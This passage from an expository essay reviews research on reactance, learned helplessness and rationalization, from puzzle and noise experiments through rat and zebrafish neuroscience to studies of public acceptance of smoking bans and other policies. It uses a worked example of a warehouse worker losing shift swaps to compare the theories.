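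Improvement can also follow a large amount of uncontrollable noise, when the model would predict helplessness. In Hejka's experiments, students who had been unable to stop a series of sounds during a complex first task did better at stopping a loud sound afterwards, whether the earlier sounds had been loud or quiet. They did worse at stopping a quiet sound, but only if the earlier sounds had been loud. A simple explanation is that people work harder to stop a noise that hurts their ears. After a simpler first task, students did worse regardless of loudness, perhaps because it was easier to notice that nothing they did mattered. Hejka points out that a disproportionate number of the studies reporting impairment had used loud noises and simple tasks.

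Pride is another possible explanation. Tennen and Eller (1977) gave students unsolvable problems, telling some that the problems were getting easier and others that they were getting harder. Although all the students had the same lack of control, those who thought they had failed increasingly easy problems did worse afterwards than those who thought the problems had been getting harder.

Frankel and Snyder (1978) tried the same idea on the later task. Students who had failed did worse than students who had succeeded if the experimenters described the later task as moderately difficult. When the experimenters called it very difficult, the students who had failed did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. If these students had concluded that effort was useless, hearing that the next task was very hard should have discouraged them further. The results make more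 sense if they were protecting their self-esteem, holding back when it would be embarrassing to try hard and fail, and trying when the task was so hard that there was no shame in failing.

Pride doesn't explain everything, because a later experiment by Mikulincer found the opposite in some conditions. Students who had blamed their first failure on outside causes did worse when the next task seemed hard. But pride could still raise scores after one failure, so a rise by itself is poor evidence of reactance. To identify reactance, an experimenter would need to give people a way to regain what they had lost, such as a chance to demand a working button, and count how many took it.

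### What a worse score means

Worse scores are easier to produce, but psychologists also disagree about what causes them. Camille Wortman herself co-wrote one of the sharpest critiques. In *Cognitions, affect, and behavior following uncontrollable outcomes*, Silver, Wortman and Klos (1982) accepted that uncontrollable outcomes reliably impair performance in the laboratory, but argued that several things other than an expectation of having no control could be responsible. They also thought the pressures of an experiment might stop people from admitting what they thought and felt, so asking them would not settle the matter.

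Very few of the early human studies even tried to measure expectations, according to *From Helplessness to Hope*, a history of the research by Maier, Peterson and Schwartz, who took part in it. This is a serious gap for the integrative model too, because an experiment that records only failures and scores can't show whether anyone's expectations changed in between.

Someone with a low score may even be trying hard. According to Maier and colleagues, people who had experienced uncontrollable outcomes sometimes kept using strategies that weren't working. These people failed to learn, but they had hardly given up. Stress could also lower scores. *Exposure to Unsolvable Anagrams Impairs Performance on the Iowa Gambling Task* reports that people who had worked on impossible anagrams did worse at a card game in which players have to learn which decks lose money over time, and notes that unsolvable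 tasks cause stress as well as helplessness. The registered report *The Use of Behavioral Reconsolidation Interference in Depressive Disorders* acknowledges the criticism that such anagrams may only cause stress, but assumes that they still produce something like helplessness.

Some students may also stop trusting the experimenter. After they fail to solve a puzzle that they were told had a solution, the same experimenter or a colleague tells them that the next task can be solved. Wortman and Brehm suggested in 1975 that students might do badly because they did not believe this. Consistent with that suggestion, Harris and Tryon (1983) found that performance got worse only when the experimenters had presented an unsolvable task as solvable. Neither lack of control nor misleading instructions significantly impaired it alone.

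The same result fits the integrative model, because only students who believed there was a solution had any control to lose. But Lubow, Rosenblatt and Weiner (1981) found no such effect of expectations. They exposed two groups to noise that nobody could stop. They told one group that it could do something about the noise, and told the other only that it would hear loud tones and should stay seated. Both groups later did worse than people who had been able to stop the noise or had heard none. If expecting control makes people vulnerable to losing it, the group that was falsely promised control should have done worse than the other.

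Sedek and Kofta (1990) separated lack of control from the experience of failing. Some of their students watched the experimenter go through a series of figures and say whether each contained the target feature, but this information allowed no solution. These students gave their answers at the end and never heard whether they were right. They later did worse at a button-pressing task than students whose problems had been solvable. Other students went through the standard procedure, in which they got feedback after every guess and were told that their solutions were wrong, and they did not get worse. So people can become less able to learn without being told that they have failed. This supports helplessness theory, but it is a problem for the many experiments that used the standard procedure, which produced no impairment here.

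### From puzzles to lasting losses

Human helplessness in the laboratory is mild. Miller and Norman pointed out in 1979 that one of the statistically significant differences in Hiroto and Seligman's research was between average times of 8 and 7.3 seconds. Winefield noted in 1982 that no experiment on people had produced anything like the passivity of the dogs, and in 1994 Hejka thought this was still true. Ethics is a good reason for the difference, since no responsible researcher would try to make students that helpless.

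The impairment is also easy to undo in people. Thornton and Powell (1974) and Koller and Kaplan (1978) found that it disappeared if they told people, before the second task, that nothing they did in the first had affected the outcome. Thornton and Powell's result is hard to interpret because the instructions to their groups also differed in other ways, but it agrees with the later one. Dogs were much harder to cure. Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968) had to take the barrier out of the box and drag the dogs from one side to the other until they began crossing on their own. People who recovered after hearing one sentence had probably drawn a sensible conclusion about a particular puzzle and then revised it.

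The early resistance may be just as superficial. Students in these experiments usually lose a freedom that the experimenter invented a few minutes earlier, by saying that a puzzle had a solution or that a button would stop a noise. They had no plans that depended on it, and they know the session will soon end. Ruth, by contrast, had been free to swap shifts for years and had organised her son's school day around that freedom.

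The experiments also cover only a narrow range of importance. Telling students that a puzzle predicts their grades makes it matter more, but not as much as a home or a marriage. Maier and colleagues note that helplessness theory for years ignored how important events were. Stoplights and pollen counts, they write, are unpleasant and uncontrollable but too trivial to make people depressed. If importance changes how people respond, as both the model and its critics believe, results from trivial losses may not carry over to serious ones.

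The experimenter always makes the second task solvable. This is reasonable for testing whether people fail to use control when they have it, but it means that giving up always counts as a mistake. Wortman and Brehm observed that control is impossible in many real situations, so stopping may be the best response and continued effort may only add stress. They suggested that the best therapy might teach people to tell controllable situations from uncontrollable ones. To study that, an experimenter would have to include a hopeless second task and see who stopped soonest. Someone who quit the hopeless task and worked at the solvable one would not be helpless, and the standard experiment cannot identify such a person.

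Laboratory experiments assign students to conditions at random, so when those who failed three problems do worse than those who failed one, the extra failures are very likely the cause. It is reasonable to conclude that repeated failure can impair later performance and that a small amount of failure sometimes improves it. The experiments don't establish that the improvement is an attempt to regain a freedom, or that the same person who resists will later become passive.

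A proper test of the sequence would follow the same people through it. Greenaway and colleagues suggest measuring motivation while people are still exposed to uncontrollable sounds, and again at several points afterwards. For a fuller test, researchers would also ask people at each point how much control they expected, and give them a real opportunity to regain it. Even that test would cover only about an hour. Silver and colleagues advised researchers to use situations closer to real life, or to study uncontrollable events that happen to people anyway. But researchers cannot randomly assign people to lose a job or a home, so studies of such events make it much harder to tell what the loss of control caused.

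## What makes people stop resisting?

In Wortman and Brehm's model, people stop resisting when their expectation of control has fallen far enough. The model has no threshold for this, and no explanation of why a low expectation should lead to passivity rather than one last desperate attempt. Later researchers have suggested that effort might stop being worthwhile, that people might learn that acting makes no difference, or that fruitless thinking might wear them out. Maier and Seligman eventually concluded that passivity is the default response to prolonged unpleasantness, and that people and animals stay active only if they detect that they have control.

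### When effort is no longer worth it

Jack Brehm later developed a general theory of effort called motivational intensity theory, which assumes that people avoid wasting effort. They do about as much as a task requires, so effort rises with difficulty until success looks impossible or not worth the trouble, and then drops to nothing. Someone who drops a coin behind a sofa will reach for it and may move the sofa. They won't take up the floorboards for a coin, but they might for a wedding ring. If either has been washed out to sea, they will do nothing.

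Difficulty therefore determines how much effort a person makes, up to a limit set by importance. People put no more effort into picking up a ring from the carpet than a coin. Schumpe and Leander summarise the theory slightly differently, saying that effort depends on importance multiplied by difficulty. In that version, people would also try harder for important things that are fairly easy to get. The difference matters when judging how much people mind a restriction. If importance only sets the limit, two people who each send one polite email of complaint may care to very different degrees, and this would not show until complaining got harder.

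*New Directions in Reactance Research*, the editorial of a 2015 special issue, describes how Wright, Agatarap and Mlynski applied the theory to lost freedoms. Reactance makes people willing to put in more effort, but what they do also depends on how much effort restoring the freedom would take and whether they can restore it at all. A furious person may do nothing because they see no way to get the freedom back, while someone mildly annoyed may only make a phone call because that is enough. Schumpe and Leander also expect reactance itself to be weakest when restoring the freedom is either very easy or impossible. They use this to explain why people object less to some policies once these have taken effect.

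In the warehouse that stopped its staff from swapping shifts, Ruth would start with something easy, such as asking her manager. If the manager refuses, she has to write to head office, and if that fails she may have to find a lawyer. Motivational intensity theory predicts that she will try harder as the easy options run out, then stop abruptly when the next step is beyond her or takes more effort than the swaps are worth, so she would resist hardest just before stopping. The 1975 model suggests a more gradual decline, because in that model reactance depends on an expectation of control, which falls with each failure.

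The theory also implies that stopping does Ruth no lasting harm. She decided that asking for swaps wasn't worth the trouble, and if a new manager made them easy, she would start asking again at once.

*Different faces of (un)controllability* (Bukowski, de Lemus and colleagues, 2018) reports that many experiments support the idea that people match their effort to a task's difficulty. But Stanek and Richter found in 2016 that people sometimps put in more effort than a task needed, and did not give up completely when success was impossible. And when people can't tell how hard a task is, their effort may depend directly on how much success matters to them. Most people who have lost a freedom are probably in that position. Ruth doesn't know whether a ninth request has a better chance than the eighth, or whether head office ever overrules its managers. So the sudden drop in effort should be clearest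 when people know exactly what it would take to get their freedom back.

### When people learn that acting makes no difference

Maier and Seligman's original theory explains how people come to believe that a goal is out of reach, which motivational intensity theory does not. In the 1960s, most researchers on animal learning thought that an action became stronger if a reward followed it and weaker if none did. As Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023) recount in *From helplessness to controllability*, Maier and Seligman's theory held that animals learn both how likely an outcome is when they act and how likely it is when they don't. Control depends on the difference between these two probabilities, as Tafet and Ortiz Alonso (2025) explain in *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*.

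To estimate this difference, a person has to try sometimes and hold back at other times. If Ruth asks every week, she never learns what would have happened without asking, but if she stops, she won't find out when a new manager would say yes. People who have given up can therefore keep believing that nothing works after it has stopped being true, because they no longer test the belief.

Maier and Seligman thought this learning causes passivity in two ways. An animal tries to escape partly because it expects escaping to bring relief, so without that expectation it tries less. Earlier learning also interferes with later learning, much as knowing a friend's old phone number makes it harder to remember the new one. This second effect has no counterpart in motivational intensity theory.

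People also have to decide whether their past failures are likely to continue. Bukowski and colleagues describe research by Mikulincer in which people who blamed their failures on a lasting cause later solved problems less well than people who blamed a temporary one. This held both for people who habitually thought that way and for people the experimenter had encouraged to, which makes it more likely that the belief itself was responsible. Any sensible learner would also distinguish lasting causes from temporary ones. If Ruth thinks the manager refused because of the Christmas rush, she can infer little about February from refusals in December.

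Unlike the usual puzzle experiments, *The Protective Effects of Perceived Control During Repeated Exposure to Aversive Stimuli* followed the same people as they lost control. Participants faced signals linked to unpleasant sounds that they could not control. They tried less to avoid the sounds in later trials than in earlier ones, and stayed fairly passive when a new unpleasant signal appeared. Their avoidance recovered when another new situation gave them real control. These results match what learning theories predict for the later part of the sequence, but comparing early trials with late ones could miss a short burst of extra effort at the start.

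The learning theory has trouble explaining how quickly helplessness can wear off. In animals, the effects of inescapable shock usually last only two or three days, and Baratta and colleagues ask why a learned effect would be so brief. Most of the helpless dogs in the 1967 experiment still failed to escape a week later, but they had first failed in the box a day after the original shocks, and that experience may have kept them passive.

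### An illustration: how many refusals does it take?

The two theories are compatible. Learning determines how likely success seems, and motivational intensity theory predicts how much effort a person will make given that estimate. The following example combines them, using invented numbers.

Suppose that the manager granted eight of Ruth's last ten requests, so she puts her chance of success at 80%. Every refusal adds one to the number of requests and nothing to the number of successes. After *n* refusals her estimate is

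*p* = 8 / (10 + *n*)

If each of Ruth's requests succeeds with probability *p*, the effort needed to get one swap is 1/*p* requests on average. She thinks a swap is worth at most five requests, so her limit, *M*, is 5. She makes the effort needed if 1/*p* is no more than *M*, and otherwise she makes none.

| Refusals so far | Estimated chance of success | Effort needed | Ruth's effort if *M* = 5 | Ruth's effort if *M* = 10 |
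|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 40% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 26.7% | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 30 | 20% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 31 | 19.5% | 5.13 | 0 | 5.13 |
| 70 | 10% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 71 | 9.9% | 10.13 | 0 | 0 |

With a limit of 5, Ruth's effort quadruples over the first 30 refusals and drops to zero after the 31st. That refusal lowers her estimate only slightly, from 20% to 19.5%, and a colleague trying to find out why she gave up would see nothing unusual about it.

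One success is enough to start Ruth asking again. It raises her estimate to 9/42, which lowers the effort needed to 4.67, below her limit. But because she has stopped asking, the success has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from a colleague who asks on her behalf. The dogs were in a similar position, and experimenters dragged them across the box until they began to cross by themselves. If the manager then refuses Ruth's next four requests, she will stop again.

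Omar, who never expected to be able to swap shifts, might start with an estimate of 1/10. He would expect to need ten requests per swap, which is over his limit of 5, so he never resists. If Ruth cared more about the swaps and had a limit of 10, she would go on until the 71st refusal. The amount of past experience matters as well. Someone with a limit of 5 who had succeeded 80 times out of 100 would start with the same 80% estimate as Ruth, but would not stop until the 301st refusal, because each failure would be a smaller part of their history.

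In this example, Ruth tries harder only because swaps have become harder to get. She isn't angry and doesn't want the swaps more than before, so her effort rises without any reactance. This is a difficulty for Wortman and Brehm's model, because an early rise in effort is supposed to be the best evidence for it over ordinary helplessness theory. To show reactance, a researcher would also need to find hostility towards the manager or a stronger desire for the swaps.

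The example also doesn't produce the deeper helplessness that importance is supposed to cause. Raising Ruth's limit from 5 to 10 delays the switch, but she still recovers after a single success. Caring more could harm her in one way. By the 71st refusal her estimate is down to 9.9%, and she might apply it to smaller matters, such as leaving early for a haircut. If she would make at most five requests for those, she would need 11 successes in a row before she thought it worth asking. So people who care a great deal might become more passive about other things because they held out longer and failed more often, though even this would not explain why Ruth would become depressed.

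Ruth also has no difficulty learning. She gives a success as much weight as a failure, unlike the dogs that escaped once and learned nothing from it. She calculates as well after 31 refusals as she did at the start.

### When thinking wears people out

The Polish psychologists Grzegorz Sedek and Mirosław Kofta thought that people lose the ability to think clearly. Someone working on an unsolvable problem keeps coming up with possible answers but can never confirm or rule them out. According to Bukowski and colleagues, Sedek and Kofta found that long exposure to such problems made people more uncertain and left them cognitively exhausted, which made them worse at learning to avoid unpleasant events. Their view that fruitless thinking causes the damage explains why, in their 1990 experiment, even students who never heard that their answers were wrong did worse afterwards.

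Exhausted people may still be trying. In an experiment by Ric and Scharnitzky (2003), long exposure to uncontrollable tasks made people less accurate but did not reduce their effort. This is hard to explain if they had decided that effort was useless. Other researchers found that after a series of unsolvable problems, people were worse at combining new information and at ignoring anything irrelevant to their goal.

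If this happened to Ruth, she might keep fighting the new rule, but badly. She might miss the appeal deadline or overlook the rule's exception for parents. Head office would hear less and less from her and might assume she had given up. Encouragement wouldn't help her much, because she would still want to continue. A friend who read the rules for her would help more.

Ordinary tiredness isn't the whole explanation, however. In three experiments, Bukowski and colleagues gave some people only unsolvable problems and gave others unsolvable problems followed by solvable ones. Everyone then had to switch quickly between two ways of sorting pictures of people, for example by age and by gender. The group that had moved on to solvable problems switched more flexibly, though in the second and third experiments the difference appeared mainly when the sorting task involved more mental conflict. If people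 were merely tired, solving more problems should have done little to help them. Their success more likely ended the uncertainty and improved their mood.

Exhaustion also doesn't easily explain why students can recover as soon as they learn that nothing they did in the first task affected the outcome. Tired people don't usually recover after hearing one sentence. Perhaps the students were still puzzling over the earlier problems, and the explanation let them stop. Without that assumption, exhaustion better explains why people give up after long, difficult problems than why they give up after pressing a button that doesn't work, which takes little thought.

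### Passivity as the default

*Anticipating control over aversive stimuli is mediated by the medial prefrontal cortex* notes that Maier and Seligman revised their theory in 2016 because of new findings about the brain. They had originally argued that animals become passive because they learn they have no control. Baratta, Seligman and Maier now think instead that prolonged unpleasant events cause passivity without any learning, and that animals that have control learn something that prevents it.

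Most of the evidence comes from rats that receive electric shocks to the tail. Some can end each shock by turning a wheel, and yoked rats receive the same shocks with a wheel that does nothing. Baratta and colleagues describe the process roughly as follows:

1. The shocks excite the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small group of cells in the brainstem, whether or not the rat can stop them.
2. Cells there release serotonin, a chemical messenger, into other parts of the brain, where it increases fear and inhibits escape.
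3. If the rat detects that turning the wheel ends the shock, cells in its medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, reduce this activity.
4. If it detects no control, the serotonin keeps building up. Receptors that normally limit its release then become less sensitive for a few days, so even a minor disturbance, such as five minutes with a young rat, causes a large release.

The researchers tested this by separating actual control from the brain's response to control. They temporarily silenced the medial prefrontal cortex in rats that had a working wheel. These rats learned to turn the wheel as well as any others, but later they were as passive as rats that had never had control. In another experiment, the researchers activated the same area in rats whose wheel did nothing, and these rats later escaped normally. This is unusually strong causal evidence, because they changed the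 brain activity directly and the passivity changed with it.

The process also explains some things that the original theory could not. Helplessness wears off after a few days because the receptors recover. It affects many kinds of behaviour, including aggression, sleep and contact with other rats, because the serotonin cells connect to many parts of the brain. Control can also protect a rat from different kinds of trouble later. Rats that had been able to stop shocks were less affected when another rat defeated them a week later, even though the defeat happened on a different floor with different experimenters. In another test, rats that had controlled shocks a week earlier pushed harder than other rats for a warm spot on a cold floor, so control seems to increase later effort as well as prevent passivity.

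If people work the same way, they stop resisting after a long period of hardship in which nothing they do has any effect, even if they never conclude that resistance is futile. Control over one hardship might then keep them active in dealing with another. Ruth might fight longer for her shifts if she could decide how to deal with the cold in the warehouse, even though that wouldn't bring back the swaps. In the illustration, control over the cold would make no difference, because her estimate depended only on her own requests.

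These findings may not apply to people. Most of the experiments used male rats, and when researchers tested females, control did not protect them. The females learned to turn the wheel just as well, but they seemed to do it out of habit, using brain areas that don't track whether an action causes its result. When the researchers blocked one effect of dopamine, another chemical messenger, in the prefrontal cortex, the females used the same areas as the males and control protected them too. In people, *Anticipating control over aversive stimuli* and *The Protective Effects of Perceived Control* both link control to the medial prefrontal cortex, but brain scans can't show that this activity keeps people from becoming passive.

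The revised theory also explains little about how people respond to losing control when they are comfortable. Maier and Seligman reported evidence that pigeons given food whatever they did were slower to learn to earn it. That fits the original theory, which predicts that free food and inescapable shocks will have similar effects on learning. By the same reasoning, someone who decides nothing but has every need met should become passive. The revised theory gives no reason to expect this, because its mechanism starts with prolonged unpleasantness. Baratta and colleagues do suggest, more speculatively, that people who have had only pleasant experiences may never build up protection against later hardship, because activating the prefrontal cortex protected rats only if it happened during shocks.

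### Giving up in a few minutes

Young zebrafish show both resistance and passivity within minutes. To keep their place in a current, they swim in the direction the scenery seems to move. In *Ketamine induces plasticity in a norepinephrine-astroglial circuit to promote behavioral perseverance*, Duque, Chen and colleagues (2024) held the fish in a gel with their tails free and projected moving stripes beneath them. For one minute, swimming changed the stripes' movement as it would in open water, and then for two minutes it had no effect. During those two minutes, the fish first swam harder and struggled, then repeatedly stopped swimming.

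In 2019, Mu and colleagues from the same research group had worked out how the fish stop swimming. Failed swims make certain neurons release norepinephrine, a chemical messenger involved in arousal. As failures continue, calcium builds up in nearby glia (brain cells other than neurons), and the glia then activate neurons that suppress swimming. The glia keep something like a running total of wasted effort, which is close to what people do according to learning theories. But a larva is unlikely to have beliefs about its chances of success, so keeping a running total doesn't require such beliefs.

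Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, found that norepinephrine causes both the early struggle and the later passivity, through different receptors. A drug that blocked one type of receptor greatly weakened the struggle, and a drug that blocked another type reduced only the passivity. Caffeine also reduced only the passivity, because it blocks adenosine, which helps stop the swimming and forms from a substance that the glia release.

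So in these fish, one signal of failure causes resistance quickly and passivity more slowly, much as failure in Wortman and Brehm's model both arouses people and lowers their hopes. The experiments also suggest that exhaustion from struggling doesn't cause the passivity, since fish that struggled less because of the first drug were, on average, about as passive as the others, although some were less so. If people are similar, someone like Omar could become passive without resisting first.

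The fish usually start swimming again within a minute, so this is more like a pause than learned helplessness. Duque and colleagues found that two days of exposure to a stress hormone made fish give up more when swimming was useless, and that a brief dose of ketamine made them persist longer, even a day later. They also found that glial activity in mice hanging by their tails rose while the mice struggled and peaked as they stopped moving. This suggests that something similar happens in mammals, but it doesn't show that the glia made the mice stop.

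Even zebrafish can become passive in more than one way, so people probably can too. *Larval Zebrafish as a Model for Mechanistic Discovery in Mental Health* describes slightly older larvae that became immobile after inescapable shocks. In those fish, a different part of the brain, the ventral habenula, was unusually active as they became immobile.

### Telling the explanations apart

People who have stopped resisting can look much the same whatever the reason. The explanations differ more on what happens just before people stop and what would make them resist again.

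| Why the person stops | Just before stopping | What would restart effort |
|---|---|---|
| Effort costs more than it is worth | Trying harder than ever | An easier way to succeed, or a greater reward |
| They have learned that acting makes no difference | Expecting less from each attempt | Successes that they believe they caused |
| Fruitless thinking has worn them out | Still trying, but making more mistakes | An end to the uncertainty, or help with the thinking |
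| Hardship has gone on too long without control | Increasingly fearful | Time away from the hardship, or a new experience of control |

Suppose the warehouse gets a new manager who approves every request, and the company tells the staff. If Ruth had stopped because asking was too much trouble, she would ask the same day. If she had learned that asking was useless, she might not believe the announcement until she had seen several requests succeed, including some of her own. If she was worn out, she might ask but fill in the form incorrectly. If she had become passive in the way the rats did, the announcement might have little effect at first, but a quiet week at home could help. A researcher could test these explanations by giving people back their control and recording how soon they try, how well they do, and what they expect to happen.

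The rats' helplessness lasts only days because the hardship stops and their receptors recover. If the hardship continued for years, this kind of passivity presumably could too. But if someone stays passive long after the hardship ends, temporary receptor changes can't be the only cause. Another might be a belief that persists because they never have a reason to test it.

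## Do people resist less when the loss is certain?

People who stop resisting a restriction sometimes come to approve of it. If the warehouse made its ban on swapping shifts permanent, Ruth might decide that fixed hours are fairer to everyone, or that she never needed the swaps as much as she thought. Psychologists call it rationalization when people judge a restriction more favourably, or the lost freedom less valuable, because they are stuck with the restriction. Wortman and Brehm's sequence does not explain why people would come to like a restriction more.

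Research on rationalization developed separately from research on reactance, and the two lead to opposite predictions about a new rule. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) proposed that people rationalize an absolute restriction, meaning one that is complete, certain and permanent, and react against any other kind. They reasoned that psychologists who found rationalization had mostly studied things that had already happened or certainly would, such as an action people couldn't undo, or inequalities that seemed a permanent part of their society. Those who found reactance had studied restrictions with a way out. A student in the record experiment could buy the missing record in a shop, and a smoker can ignore a health warning.

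### Two experiments on drivers

In the first experiment, 76 undergraduates read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. A control group read nothing else. Another group read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. The rest read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. The students then rated how much they supported lower limits and how much the limits would annoy them.

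Students who thought the law was certain were more favourable to it than the control group. Those who thought it might fail were less favourable than the control group, although this difference narrowly missed the usual cut-off for significance (p = 0.06). Both differences were larger and significant among frequent drivers (p = 0.02 for each), but neither appeared among infrequent drivers.

Laurin and colleagues had expected this, because they think people are motivated both to defend a freedom and to make peace with losing it. Someone who hardly drives has no reason to do either. Likewise, Lena, who doesn't mind when she works, would be unlikely to fight or praise the ban on swaps, while Ruth's opinion could move a long way in either direction. So the people who care most about a freedom may also talk themselves out of wanting it most thoroughly when they are sure it has gone.

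A simpler explanation is that the students judged the law by its chances of passing. They may have assumed that a law certain to pass was probably a good idea because nobody objected to it, and that a law officials could still reject might have something wrong with it. This doesn't explain why only frequent drivers changed their opinion, but Laurin and colleagues designed their second experiment to test the explanation more directly.

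In one experiment, researchers told 258 Americans about the dangers of using a phone while driving. Some then read that the government would definitely ban it, some that there was a small chance officials would vote the ban down, and some that there was a reasonable chance. The rest read nothing about a ban. The information was about the United States for half of each group and about India for the other half. Everyone rated how important using a phone while driving was to them and how much it would bother them if they couldn't.

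Readers in both halves had the same information about how much opposition the ban faced, but only the American ban had a significant effect on their opinions. If they were only using the information about opposition to judge whether a ban was sensible, the Indian ban should have changed their opinions too.

| What people read about an American ban | Compared with people who read the same about India | Compared with people who read about no American ban |
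|---|---|---|
| It will definitely take effect | Valued phone use less (p = 0.001) | Valued phone use less (p = 0.06) |
| Small chance that officials reject it | Valued it more (p = 0.04) | Valued it more (p = 0.10) |
| Reasonable chance that officials reject it | Valued it more (p = 0.03) | Valued it more (p = 0.02) |

Laurin and colleagues report smaller p-values for most of these comparisons, but they seem to have calculated them with three degrees of freedom instead of the one that a comparison of two groups has. With one degree of freedom, as in the table, the comparisons with India remain significant, but two of the three comparisons with people who read about no ban do not. The test of the overall pattern across all eight groups doesn't have this problem, and its result is strong (p < 0.001). The experiment is therefore good evidence that certain and uncertain bans change people's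 responses in different directions, but weaker evidence about how much each changes them compared with no ban.

India was also a rather distant comparison. An American could reasonably think that a decision by Indian officials is weak evidence about whether it is safe to phone while driving in America. A ban in another American state would have been a better test.

### Why a small chance might matter

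People responded about as strongly to a ban with a small chance of failing as to one with a reasonable chance, but very differently to a ban with no chance of failing. In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They’re Stuck With*, Kristin Laurin explains that people are better off giving up if they can't do anything about a restriction, but if they might beat it, wanting the forbidden thing more will motivate them to fight. The pattern fits the sudden stop predicted by motivational intensity theory better than the gradual decline predicted by the 1975 model.

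However, the experiment varied the chance that politicians would reject the ban, while Wortman and Brehm's model is about whether people expect to have control over the outcome. A family waiting for a visa decision may have hope but no control. If hope alone is enough to sustain reactance, people could stay angry for a long time about a decision they know they can't influence. For example, a manager who tells Ruth that head office will "probably" confirm the ban next month might keep her angrier than one who tells her it is final, although she has no say in either case.

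Both experiments also varied only certainty, one of the three things that make a restriction absolute. Uhl-Haedicke, Klackl and colleagues (2019) came closer to testing permanence in *Turning Restriction Into Change*. They told 109 students at the University of Salzburg about a scheme to improve the university through chores such as collecting rubbish and turning off lights. Some students were told they could volunteer, and others that they would have to take part, either indefinitely or for a six-month trial followed by a review. The students then watched a film about ocean pollution and rated the chores.

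Neither kind of compulsion made a significant difference on average. Students who cared a lot about the environment rated the chores higher when they were compulsory, and students who cared less rated them lower, whether the duty was permanent or on trial. If permanence alone made people rationalize, the less environmentally minded students should have come to like a permanent duty, but they liked it less than volunteering. Uhl-Haedicke and colleagues were mainly studying the effects of imagining oneself in someone else's position, and their groups were small, so this is only weak evidence against Laurin's theory. It suggests that people find a permanent rule easier to accept if they already agree with its purpose.

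### Noticing the restriction

Whether people react against a rule also depends on whether they think about what it takes away. Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013), in *Response to restrictive policies*, found reactance only when they got people to focus their full attention on what a policy restricted. When nothing drew attention to the restriction, people endorsed the policy and played down the freedom they were losing. They did the same when the experimenters pointed out the restriction but limited people's mental capacity to deal with it.

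Reactance may take more thought than acceptance. Ruth, with a shift to finish and a son to collect, might read the notice about swaps and think it sounds reasonable, then get angry on Saturday when a colleague explains what it means for her. Sedek and Kofta believed that fruitless thinking wears people out. If so, it might also make them more willing to approve of whatever they have been struggling against.

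Surveys could find more reactance than existed before anyone asked. Someone who has never thought of a parking scheme as a loss of freedom may start to when a researcher asks how much it restricts their freedom.

Attention can also interfere with rationalization. Rationalizing involves self-deception, so people find it harder when they can catch themselves doing it, according to *Rationalization*, a web page from Laurin's research group, the UBC MAGIC Lab.

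### When a rule takes effect

The drivers in the 2012 experiments were judging laws that had not taken effect. In *Inaugurating Rationalization*, Laurin (2018) used three real events to test whether people rationalize an expected change more once it happens.

The first was San Francisco's 2014 ban on selling plastic water bottles. Laurin recruited residents through Facebook and found that those who answered just after the ban began were more positive about it than those who answered just before. Only 29 people answered before and 50 after, according to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*. The two groups were made up of different people, so their views on bottles may have differed even before the ban.

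The second study followed 248 smokers in Ontario, where a new law banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. They had already estimated how much of their smoking they did in such places. Two days before the law took effect, 127 of them answered again and gave much the same estimates as before. The other 121 answered again two days after it took effect and gave lower estimates than before. Laurin thinks they adjusted their memories so that the law would seem to affect them less. They may also have been reluctant to tell a researcher about smoking in places where it had just become illegal.

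The third event was Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. Laurin surveyed the same Americans twice before it and once in the three days after, according to Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*. Their attitudes to the Trump presidency became more positive after the inauguration, even among people who had preferred another candidate or thought Trump performed poorly that day. Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* reports that the sample was 621 people and that the change did not depend on whether they had recently learned anything that altered their opinion of Trump. Of the three studies, this is the most convincing and the only one that Laurin preregistered, meaning that she published her plan in advance. But a new president does not restrict people the way a smoking ban does, and the days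 around an inauguration are unusual in other ways.

Everyone had known for weeks that Trump would become president, so growing certainty did not cause the change. Participants reported that the presidency felt more real after he took office, and this seemed to explain the change in attitudes. Laurin suggests that once a situation is real, people feel less able to change it and more able to change how they respond to it. If so, an opinion poll taken before a rule takes effect will overestimate how much people will object to it afterwards.

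### Before and after

Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm (2025), in *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation*, tested this idea on a much larger scale. They first looked at surveys from 2005 and 2006 in which 49,674 people in 26 European countries said how strongly they opposed smoking bans. Three of the countries introduced workplace bans between the two surveys. According to Faunalytics' *Getting Past The Growing Pains Of Systemic Policy Change*, opposition fell by 17% in Scotland and 6% in Belgium, but did not fall significantly in Spain.

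The Spanish ban was partial, and Granulo and colleagues speculate that this prolonged the debate. That would fit Laurin's theory, since a partial ban isn't absolute. Uhl-Haedicke and colleagues mention similar research from Switzerland, where smoking bans gained acceptance over time in areas with strict rules and were less popular where the rules were looser. But the enormous number of respondents is a little misleading, because the comparison is between only three countries, which differed in much more than the strictness of their bans.

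Six preregistered experiments followed, with a total of 4,629 people in Britain and Germany. Each person read about a policy that would begin in a year or one that had begun a year ago. The policies included higher taxes on cars, alcohol and meat, compulsory vaccination, a speed limit on German motorways, and a ban on driving to work. People were angrier about the future policies in every case, though the difference was smaller for some, such as the meat tax. The difference did not depend on whether people supported vaccination or speed limits in general. Overall, resistance was 16% lower for policies described as already in force.

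Granulo and colleagues explain this by a change in what people pay attention to. Before a rule begins, people think about what they will lose. Once it is in place, they think less about that and more about what society gains. Three of the experiments tested this explanation:

- When 600 people read about the ban on driving to work, those who thought it was still to come focused more on their personal losses.
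- In an experiment with 1,635 people, those who had to write about their personal losses resisted the ban more.
- In another with 622 people, those who read about its intended benefits to society resisted it less.

These experiments are larger and more careful than most research on reactance, and they show that attention to losses can cause resistance. But reading that a tax began last year is different from having paid it for a year. Someone who reads about an established rule may also assume it is harder to reverse, so some of the difference in resistance may come from certainty rather than attention.

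There was apparently no control group like the one in the 2012 experiments, so a fall in resistance doesn't show approval. For example, a person whose anger about a tax drops from 5 to 4 on a six-point scale is still angry.

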